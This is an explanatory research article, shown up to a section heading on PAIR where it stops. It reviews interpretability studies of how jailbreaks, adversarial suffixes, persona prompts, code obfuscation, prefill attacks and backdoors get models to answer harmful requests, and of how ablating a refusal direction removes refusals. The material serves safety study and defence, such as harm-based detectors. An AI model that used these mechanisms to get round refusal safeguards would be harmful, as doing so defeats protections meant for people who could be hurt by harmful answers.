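# Do jailbreaks and backdoors suppress a language model's refusal mechanism or bypass it?

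## What it means to suppress or to bypass refusal

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to follow users' instructions but refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. These refusals are unreliable, and two kinds of attack can make a model comply instead. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. For example, if a tutoring model refuses to give out homework answers, a pupil could jailbreak it by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a set trigger. For example, if some of the training examples pair a nonsense word with a reply in French, the model may answer English questions in English unless they contain that word, in which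 case it answers in French. In the backdoors discussed here, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refuses.

Jailbreaks and backdoors both make a model answer requests it should have refused, but what happens inside the model may differ greatly from one attack to the next. Researchers tend to say that an attack "suppresses" refusal, using that word for several mechanisms that have little in common. Telling these mechanisms apart requires some knowledge of how a chat model produces an answer.

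### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the final vector at the last position to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The system converts the scores to probabilities, uses them to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Whether an answer starts with a refusal therefore depends on whether an opening like "I'm sorry" scores higher than one like "Sure".

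Most chat models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector kept for each token is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

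Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At each token, a head divides a total weight of one among that token and the tokens before it, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. A head that puts more weight on one part of the prompt therefore has less for the rest. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and applies the same transformation to each token's vector separately, without moving information between tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

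Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later component writes the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons read information from the stream and write its negative, which they suggested frees up space. A component could cancel a refusal signal in the same way.

Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, and a vector's length along a direction measures how strongly that concept is present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports such a direction for refusal, known as the refusal direction, in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stops refusals, and adding it causes them, even for harmless requests.

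Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request itself, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template tokens between the request and the answer are the assistant-start tokens. They are the last tokens the model processes before it starts its answer. Because attention heads can't read later tokens, they are also the first positions where a head can read the whole request. That is why Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction there.

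Language models learn to refuse during training. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of conversations. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that useful answers become more likely after harmless requests and refusals become more likely after harmful ones. The same weights that produce recipes and computer code also produce refusals, with no separate refusal module, so researchers have to discover afterwards where in the network refusal happens.

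### Active inhibition, missing input and bypass

Asking whether an attack suppresses refusal or goes around it suggests two possibilities. There are at least three.

In *active inhibition*, the model detects the harmful request and the components that produce refusal still work, but another component subtracts from the refusal signal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering, describes a possible example. Where the refusal signal collapses, a small fraction of attention heads, which the study calls Refusal Suppression Heads, contribute strongly against refusal.

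In *missing input*, the components that produce refusal work, and nothing opposes them, but they do not receive the harmful content. Consistent with this, *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe part of the prompt falls during attacks that replace tokens one by one, refine a prompt template, or give the model many examples to imitate.

In a *bypass*, the refusal signal has its usual strength, but another route determines the output. This may happen in multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, where models told to reply with a single letter answer questions that they often refuse in open form. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) traced the letter to particular attention heads in a Llama model. Removing those heads raised the estimated probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers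 changed little. That recovery is small, and an equivalent test on a Qwen model gave a smaller one, so a competing route can be only part of the explanation. The paper's title uses "suppresses" to mean that a rival answer wins out over refusal, whereas in the study of reasoning models, suppression means that certain heads weaken the refusal signal.

Active inhibition and missing input are easy to confuse because both leave the refusal direction less active than when the user asks the same thing plainly. This lower activity is a weakened refusal signal, a term that describes a measurement and implies no cause. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal state was less similar to the refusal direction under jailbreak prompts, and concluded that the prompts "actively" inhibit the direction. A drop in similarity cannot establish that, because it would also occur if attention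 heads never attended to the request.

A model can also comply when the refusal direction is active in the prompt. *HARC* (2026), which tracked harm and refusal signals under several attacks, found this under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

### A toy example

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Let a model's tendency to refuse come down to one score:

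refusal score = 2 × harm evidence × share of attention on the request − inhibition

Harm evidence is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a plainly harmful one. The model refuses when the refusal score exceeds the compliance score, which is normally 1.

A plain harmful request gets 80% of the attention and meets no inhibition, so the refusal score is 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the model refuses. If an attack draws attention away until the request gets only 20%, the score falls to 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the model complies. If a different attack leaves attention at 80% but switches on a component that subtracts 1.2, the score is also 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the model complies. The refusal score alone therefore can't distinguish these two attacks. In a bypass, the refusal score stays at 1.6, but the model complies because the score for complying rises to 2.

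The cases separate once someone tries to repair them. Each cell below gives the refusal score, then the score for complying, then the result.

| Case | No repair | Attention back to 0.8 | Inhibition removed | Score for complying back to 1 | Refusal vector worth 1.2 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | 0.4 v 1, complies | 1.6 v 1, refuses | 0.4 v 1, complies | 0.4 v 1, complies | 1.6 v 1, refuses |
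| Active inhibition | 0.4 v 1, complies | 0.4 v 1, complies | 1.6 v 1, refuses | 0.4 v 1, complies | 1.6 v 1, refuses |
| Bypass | 1.6 v 2, complies | 1.6 v 2, complies | 1.6 v 2, complies | 1.6 v 1, refuses | 2.8 v 2, refuses |
| Harmless request, no attack | 0 v 1, complies | 0 v 1, complies | 0 v 1, complies | 0 v 1, complies | 1.2 v 1, refuses |

Three of the repairs each work in only one case, so their success identifies the cause. Adding a refusal vector works in every case, and it also makes the model refuse the harmless request.

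Real attacks are more complicated than this. A disguised request may lower the harm evidence itself. If the evidence falls to 0.25 while attention stays at 80%, the result is again 0.4. This also counts as missing input, because the harmful content does not reach the components that produce refusal, but restoring attention would not help.

### What measuring, removing and restoring can prove

Researchers have three ways of finding out which case they are looking at. They can measure a signal, remove it, or restore it.

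Measuring is the easiest method. If the refusal direction is as active under attack as it is for the plain request, a weakened signal cannot explain the compliance. If it is less active, the cause is still unknown, and measuring other quantities, such as where the heads attend, narrows the possibilities. Measurement cannot show that a signal affects refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. Activations at some layer may predict refusal well but play no part in it, because something in an earlier layer drives both. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that can steer refusal need not be the only way the model represents it, which limits what both strong and weak readings can show. For example, a normal reading along one direction could hide a loss somewhere else.

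Removing a signal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Researchers usually do this with directional ablation, which deletes a vector's component along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, but they can also delete the output of a whole attention head. If the model stops refusing certain prompts when researchers remove the refusal direction, refusal depended on that direction for those prompts. If removing a head during an attack restores refusal, the head contributed to the attack's success. Researchers need another measurement to determine whether the head weakened the refusal signal or promoted a competing answer.

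A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which normally contribute little to a task but take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in an idealised model where several components carry the same information, restoring any one of them can flip a decision even though removing any one does not.

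Researchers can also test whether restoring activations brings refusal back. In activation patching, they save internal activations from a run in which the model refused, copy some of them into a run in which it complied, and see whether it now refuses. If it does, the copied activations are sufficient to restore refusal under those conditions, but this does not show that their absence caused the compliance. Steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream, is even weaker evidence (see the last column of the table), because a vector that makes the model refuse any request will also make it refuse under attack, regardless of how the attack worked.

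Two experiments support this. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, restored refusal by shifting the model's internal state towards its state without one part of the role-play prompt. When that part was the fictional scenario, the same shift also raised refusals of matched benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and 87.4 points in a Gemma model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a control on a prefill attack, which forces the answer to begin with an agreeable phrase. Replacing the internal state at the start of the answer with the average state from harmful prompts brought refusal back to 100%, but so did using the average state from benign prompts. The replacement had only disrupted the attack, and the model then refused by default.

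Side effects of this kind are a general risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that ablation and steering can both push a model into states it would never reach on its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) notes that patching studies assume, usually without saying so, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had established.

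A restoration is more informative when it reverses one suspected change and leaves everything else as the attack left it. Comparing it with a random edit of the same size and checking harmless requests then guard against the failures above. Even so, the result can mislead, because an attack may make two changes at once. Suppose that in the toy model it lowers attention to 0.6 and also subtracts 0.5, giving a refusal score of 0.7. Restoring attention alone raises the score to 1.1, and removing the subtraction alone raises it to 1.2. Either repair brings refusal back, so each change looks like the whole explanation. If the attack instead lowers attention to 0.2 and subtracts 1.2, the score is −0.8. Either repair alone then raises it only to 0.4, too low for refusal to return, so each change looks irrelevant.

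Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates and suggest running the test in both directions. Besides repairing the attacked run, researchers can insert each change by itself into a plain request. Either change alone stops the refusal in the severe double attack, but not in the mild one.

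## The refusal direction and how adversarial suffixes weaken it

The claim that jailbreaks suppress refusal comes largely from Arditi and colleagues. They identified the refusal direction in 13 chat models with public weights, which came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They then showed that one jailbreak made the direction much less active in one of these models.

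### Extracting the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each assistant-start token. For each of these places they averaged the vectors from each group and took the difference:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging cancels most of what varies between requests, such as topic, and keeps what separates the two groups. If the harmful average were (4, 6) and the harmless average were (1, 2), r would be (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4). The arithmetic is the same for real residual vectors, which have thousands of entries.

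r includes anything that differs consistently between the groups. The harmful requests describe something dangerous and the models also refuse them, so r could represent danger, refusal or a mixture. Arditi and colleagues call r the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and they leave open what it represents.

A model with 32 layers and five assistant-start tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. To choose one, the researchers tested each candidate on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless instructions. Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they looked only at the first token of the answer and computed

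refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open that model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". The metric is above zero when a refusal opening is more likely than not.

They picked the candidate vector whose removal lowered this metric most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to push the metric above zero on harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because removing one close to the output might only stop the model from producing the word "I".

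### What removing and adding the direction showed

Directional ablation uses the formula

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of one. The dot product r̂·x measures how far x extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In the example above, r has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If x is (5, 5), then r̂·x is 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so no later component could write the direction back. To add the direction they used x' = x + r, at every token but only in the layer that r came from.

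They tested ablation on 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but with the refusal direction ablated, they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. They tested addition on 100 harmless requests, which the models seldom refused normally but mostly refused once the direction was added. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

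Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that the models mostly stopped refusing the test requests without it and that adding it produced refusals. Other directions could have the same effects, and some refusals might not depend on this one. The researchers had also selected the direction for these two effects, though on different prompts, so they present the result as an existence proof. The result was weaker in some models than in others. In Llama 3 70B, adding the selected vector brought the average refusal metric on harmless prompts to only 0.13, where 0 means even odds of refusal.

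The evidence suggests that ablation does not stop refusals simply by damaging the model. With the direction removed, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 percentage points of its original result on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that some of its questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse.

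A further experiment suggests that something other than this one direction also helps to prevent harmful answers in Llama 2 when the model's default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) is present. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in a standard benchmark without the system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording did not fully account for the gap. Including a system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models.

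### A suffix that weakens the signal

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an optimisation program constructs to make a model answer the harmful request that precedes the suffix. The most widely studied such program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B, their smallest model, and 128 harmful requests that the model refuses. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding nonsense. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token before the answer. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

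The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level of harmless requests. The refusal signal was weak in this case, so the attack was not a pure bypass.

One suffix in one small model could be a special case. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on requests other than the ones they were made for. For each pair of request and suffix they calculated the "suffix push", which is how much the suffix lowers the reading along the refusal direction:

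push = r·(state for the plain request) − r·(state with the suffix)

They also measured how far the suffix moved the internal state at right angles to r, and how strongly the request activated r without the suffix. They used a regression to estimate how well the push and these two quantities predicted jailbreak success. With the other quantities at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 20 to 40 in Qwen 2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2. Movement at right angles to r had much smaller effects, which were positive in some models and negative in others. Requests that activated r more strongly were harder to jailbreak, and this effect was significant in three of the four models.

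These are correlations, so the push away from refusal might be a by-product of whatever makes a suffix work. Ball and colleagues therefore changed the optimisation to favour suffixes with a larger push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, then fell below 1.4% when they favoured a larger push too heavily. This is modest evidence that the push helps cause suffixes to succeed.

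### Missing input or active inhibition?

To find out why the signal weakened in Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues looked at the components that write it. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the refusal reading at the last token is a sum (leaving aside a final rescaling step):

r̂·x = r̂·(initial token vector) + r̂·(output of each attention head) + r̂·(output of each MLP)

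They picked the eight attention heads that contribute most to this sum on harmful requests without a suffix. Adding the adversarial suffix sharply reduced these heads' contributions and shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes caused no comparable shift.

The refusal mechanism seems to be missing input, because these heads' attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the prompt. The token order supports this reading, since the suffix comes after the request and cannot change the vectors at the request's tokens. Those vectors still carry all of the harmful content, but less of it reaches these heads.

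Active inhibition is still possible, however. Arditi and colleagues chose heads that add to refusal on plain requests, so they would have missed any head that does nothing on a plain request but suppresses refusal when the suffix is present. They also did not test whether returning the heads' attention to the request restores refusal.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, came closer to such a test. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and sampled 1,000 successful attacks. In each attack, they prevented one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, but only occasionally when they did it to tokens further on. Attention from those start tokens to the suffix mattered most even when the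 researchers began the answer with an agreeable phrase, so the suffix does more than get the model to start with that phrase.

They then ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The attention output at these few tokens is therefore usually enough to determine whether an attack works.

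Neither experiment distinguishes between two explanations: the suffix may draw attention away from the request, or it may add something that actively inhibits refusal. When a head cannot attend to the suffix, its attention shifts back to the request and the other tokens. Blocking attention to the suffix therefore restores the missing input from the request and also removes whatever the suffix was adding. Copying the attention output also transfers both changes together.

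A defence that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested gives a better clue to how the suffix works. They found the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the assistant-start tokens that had the highest attention weights, and shrank each to a tenth of its size. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, to 16% in Qwen 2.5 and to 24% in Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general usefulness dropped by about two percentage points at most. This suggests that the suffix does more than draw attention away from the request. The defence shrank the contributions after the heads had divided up their attention, so the request did not get the removed weight. If drawing attention away were the suffix's only effect, the defence should have done little, at least within a single layer.

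The suffix's own contribution therefore probably matters, as well as what it displaces. It might actively inhibit refusal by subtracting from it, or strengthen a competing answer. The evidence is indirect because shrinking a large contribution also raises the relative share of the others when the model next rescales the vector, and can change where heads attend in later layers. Some of the weakened contributions may also have come from the request itself. A cleaner test would restore attention to the request while keeping the suffix's contribution at its attacked level.

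Ben-Tov and colleagues call the suffix's takeover of the assistant-start tokens "hijacking". They measured its strength by the share of the attention output at the last token that comes from the suffix:

share = (suffix's contribution · total attention output) / (length of total attention output)²

The shares of all the tokens add up to one. GCG suffixes had shares at least 1.5 times as large as those of other added texts, including random strings, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The share also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal, meaning they work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, hijacking strength in layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The most universal suffixes all hijacked strongly, but a correlation of this size leaves much of the variation unexplained. Hijacking was also strong in some attacks that the model refused,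 so it does not guarantee success.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how much the suffix contributes but leave open which directions it strengthens. Their measure therefore cannot show how much of the contribution points against refusal.

### A harm signal that survives the suffix

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, seems to conflict with these findings. It reports that an adversarial suffix barely affects how well a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless instructions. The researchers paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and extracted the main direction along which Vicuna 13B's internal states differed. Readings along this direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, with or without a suffix, even though Vicuna refused only 16% of harmful requests when the suffix was present. The researchers concluded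 that the model still represents the requests as harmful and that something else must explain why it complies.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a classifier can stay accurate while the signal it uses weakens. Suppose harmful requests score 10, harmless ones score 0, and the classifier's cutoff is 5. A suffix that lowers the harmful scores to 6 weakens the signal by 40%, but the classifier still labels every request correctly. The two studies also used different models and may have measured different things, since harm and refusal appear to have separate directions.

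Zou and colleagues also strengthened the harm signal during the attack, using an operation that depends on how the model represents each request. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of benign instructions followed fell only from 98% to 92%. Adding the harm vector to every request raised refusals to 81%, and the model again followed 92% of benign instructions. A vector that forced refusal regardless of the request would have blocked the benign instructions too, so the model must still have been distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones with the suffix present.

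This rules out the most extreme version of the missing-input account, in which no harmful content gets past the suffix. The attention heads that write the refusal direction may still receive too little information about harm, while other heads carry that information to the end of the prompt.

### One direction or several

All of these measurements treat refusal as a single direction, and later work has challenged that. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left harmless answers unchanged. They then extended the search to whole sets of directions of the form

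r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another. Such a set is a cone, because it contains every mixture of the b vectors but none of their opposites. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

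Two directions can be orthogonal and still belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two orthogonal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, as would happen if both were part of one mechanism. They therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction leaves the activation along the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-of-means direction.

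This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses them all. An optimiser may find directions that affect the output but play little part in normal refusals. The search also used the original direction to generate its target answers, and the researchers acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited how distinct the results could be. They then optimised suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so a prompt can influence that direction, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary adversarial suffixes do.

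*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) instead compared different reasons for refusing, using difference-of-means directions for 11 sets of prompts. These included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly different. Adding any of them still had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The style of the refusal did change, with some directions producing warnings about harm and others producing statements that the model has no body or did not understand the question.

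Removing the directions gave more varied results. On a common set of requests that the models had refused, removing the direction calculated from general safety prompts stopped 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 prompt sets stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The mixture still gives a single direction, so the result supports Arditi and colleagues' basic finding, but it also shows how much depends on which prompts are averaged. Arditi and colleagues' own harmful prompts came from three collections. Joad and colleagues also report that when they tested each kind of refusal separately, removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures on the common set.

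The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* presents preliminary evidence that even safety refusals are split. In models of about 9 billion parameters, it reports two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. The post adds that the evidence does not yet show that the two have different causes.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identified a small group of features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that contribute to refusal across seven categories of harm, along with others specific to certain categories. Forcing the category-specific features to negative values cut the activity of the general refusal features by about half in both models,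 compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama for random features. The category-specific features therefore seem to detect harm and help activate the general ones.

Jailbreaks weakened the general refusal features too. Yeo and colleagues compared prompts reworded to look harmless with plainly harmful versions of the same requests. When the rewording succeeded, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% less active. Readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire reduced the features' activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. The refusal signal therefore weakens under readable jailbreaks as well as unreadable suffixes. However, the search for refusal features began with those close to the refusal direction and would have missed parts of refusal that lie far from it.

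### Why removing one direction can be enough

If refusal has several parts, it may seem odd that removing one direction stops most refusals. One reason is that the parts overlap. Suppose each kind of refusal has a direction made of a shared part c and a part of its own:

d₁ = c + s₁, d₂ = c + s₂, and so on up to d₁₁

Suppose every part has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest. Any two of these directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Averaging all 11 gives c plus only a small remainder, because the separate parts point in different directions. Ablating this average from any of the 11 directions removes c completely, while ablating d₁ from d₂ leaves half of c in place. If the model refuses whenever more than 0.4 of c remains, ablating the average stops every kind of refusal, but ablating d₁ stops only the first kind.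 This would explain why the mixed direction worked so much better than most of the separate ones.

The parts can also act in sequence. If harm features feed general refusal features, blocking either set stops the refusal. Backup components could defeat such an intervention. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. But directional ablation acts at every layer, so it also blocks any backup that writes along the same direction.

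Independent directions need a different explanation, since removing one leaves the others intact. Their effects may add up. If three directions contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to a refusal score, the total is 1.2. If the model refuses only above 1, removing any one direction stops the refusal, so each looks necessary. A request that activates all three twice as strongly scores 2.4, and the model still refuses it after any one is removed. This would explain why removing several independent directions together produced more harmful answers than removing one.

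An attack could also mainly weaken a refusal direction independent of r. Researchers who measured only r and got a normal reading could mistake this for a bypass.

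## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the refusal direction could reflect harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two using cases where a model mistakenly refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

### Two positions in the prompt

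Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that models refused harmful requests much less often when the prompt left out the assistant-start tokens. This is odd because these tokens add no information about what the user wants, and the model can already attend to the whole request at its last token. The researchers suspected that refusal forms at the assistant-start tokens, after the model has recognised the harm.

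To check, they recorded the internal state at the last token of the request and at the last assistant-start token. At each position they found the centre of two groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then took the model's mistakes and calculated

s = similarity to the refused harmful group − similarity to the answered harmless group

If a position tracks harm, s should be high for harmful requests that the model answered and low for harmless requests that it refused. If it tracks refusal, the reverse should hold. Zhao and colleagues found the harm pattern at the last token of the request and the refusal pattern at the last assistant-start token. They also checked the tokens in between and just before, and only the last token of the request showed the harm pattern in every model.

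These requests contained no jailbreak. The researchers note that the model may have answered some harmful requests because it misjudged them as harmless. In that case, the assistant-start tokens would also track harm, but inaccurately. Ruling out this alternative explanation requires an intervention.

### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is calculated in much the same way but at a later token, yet Zhao and colleagues report that the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show what each represents. A model would refuse to give a cake recipe whether the added vector made the recipe seem dangerous or just made "Sorry"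 more likely.

The reply-inversion test gets round this by making harm call for an agreeable word. The researchers placed each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model along each direction. Their two worked examples came out as follows:

| The user wants to | No steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
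|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | "No" | direction added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| make a bomb | "Certainly" | direction subtracted: "No" | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake question changes the answer to "Certainly", as if making a cake were dangerous. A vector that only encouraged refusals would not do this, since "Certainly" is a typical way to start complying. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", which is weak evidence by itself because a vector with no effect would do the same. The bomb question gives stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction there changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", a denial that a bomb could cause harm. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

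One objection is that "No" is not a true refusal in this test, because it answers the question and a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. If so, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal and may be misnamed. The researchers replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that convey refusal in context, and that the prompt here allowed only two words. They accepted that this effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. They also said that without the instruction to pick one of the two words, the steered model may either decline or give an answer similar to "No".

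The objection leaves it unclear what the refusal direction represents, but it only slightly weakens the result for the harmfulness direction. The same vector produces a refusal after a plain request and "Certainly" in the inverted test, so it can't simply be promoting one set of words.

### Recognising harm without refusing

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, training could remove refusal and leave recognition in place. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed, but the harm signal at the end of the request stayed largely the same. The training seems to have broken the link between the two steps.

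Part of the harm signal may predate safety training. The exploratory forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions extracted late in pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, could modestly steer the finished chat model. Directions extracted after later training stages steered it much more effectively.

Jailbreaks can also separate the harm signal from the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewrites and prompt templates. The refusal signal was generally low across these attacks, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. The researchers used this to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's own state at the end of the request is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with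 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

In about three quarters of these successful attacks, Qwen2 answered the request even though its internal state still resembled its state for harmful requests. The harmful content had reached the end of the request, but either too little of it reached the components that produce refusal, or something opposed those components. We can't tell which from the detector's accuracy. In the remaining quarter, the persuasion seems to have obscured the harm at the earlier position too. Kwon found a similar gap under prefill attacks, where a classifier gave harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on prompts that the model then answered.

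### Three attacks that affect the signals differently

In *HARC*, researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities measured both signals under three jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They calculated the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the assistant-start tokens. The attacks were a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions; PAIR's automated rewriting; and code obfuscation, which hides the request in a programming task. At layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers, successful attacks gave these readings:

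| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| Persona prompt | High | Low |
| PAIR | Below zero | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The persona prompt fits the pattern that Zhao and colleagues described, in which the model recognises the harm but the refusal signal does not follow. Chowdhury and colleagues later examined the link between recognition and refusal in role-play prompts. With code obfuscation, the refusal mechanism seems to lack input because the evidence of harm is itself weak, since the model's state before it answers is close to its state for a harmless request.

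The three attacks divide cleanly in only one model. In Qwen, code obfuscation again resembles harmless requests, but the persona prompt and PAIR both give moderate to high readings on both directions, with the persona prompt closer to plain harmful requests.

### Does PAIR bypass refusal?

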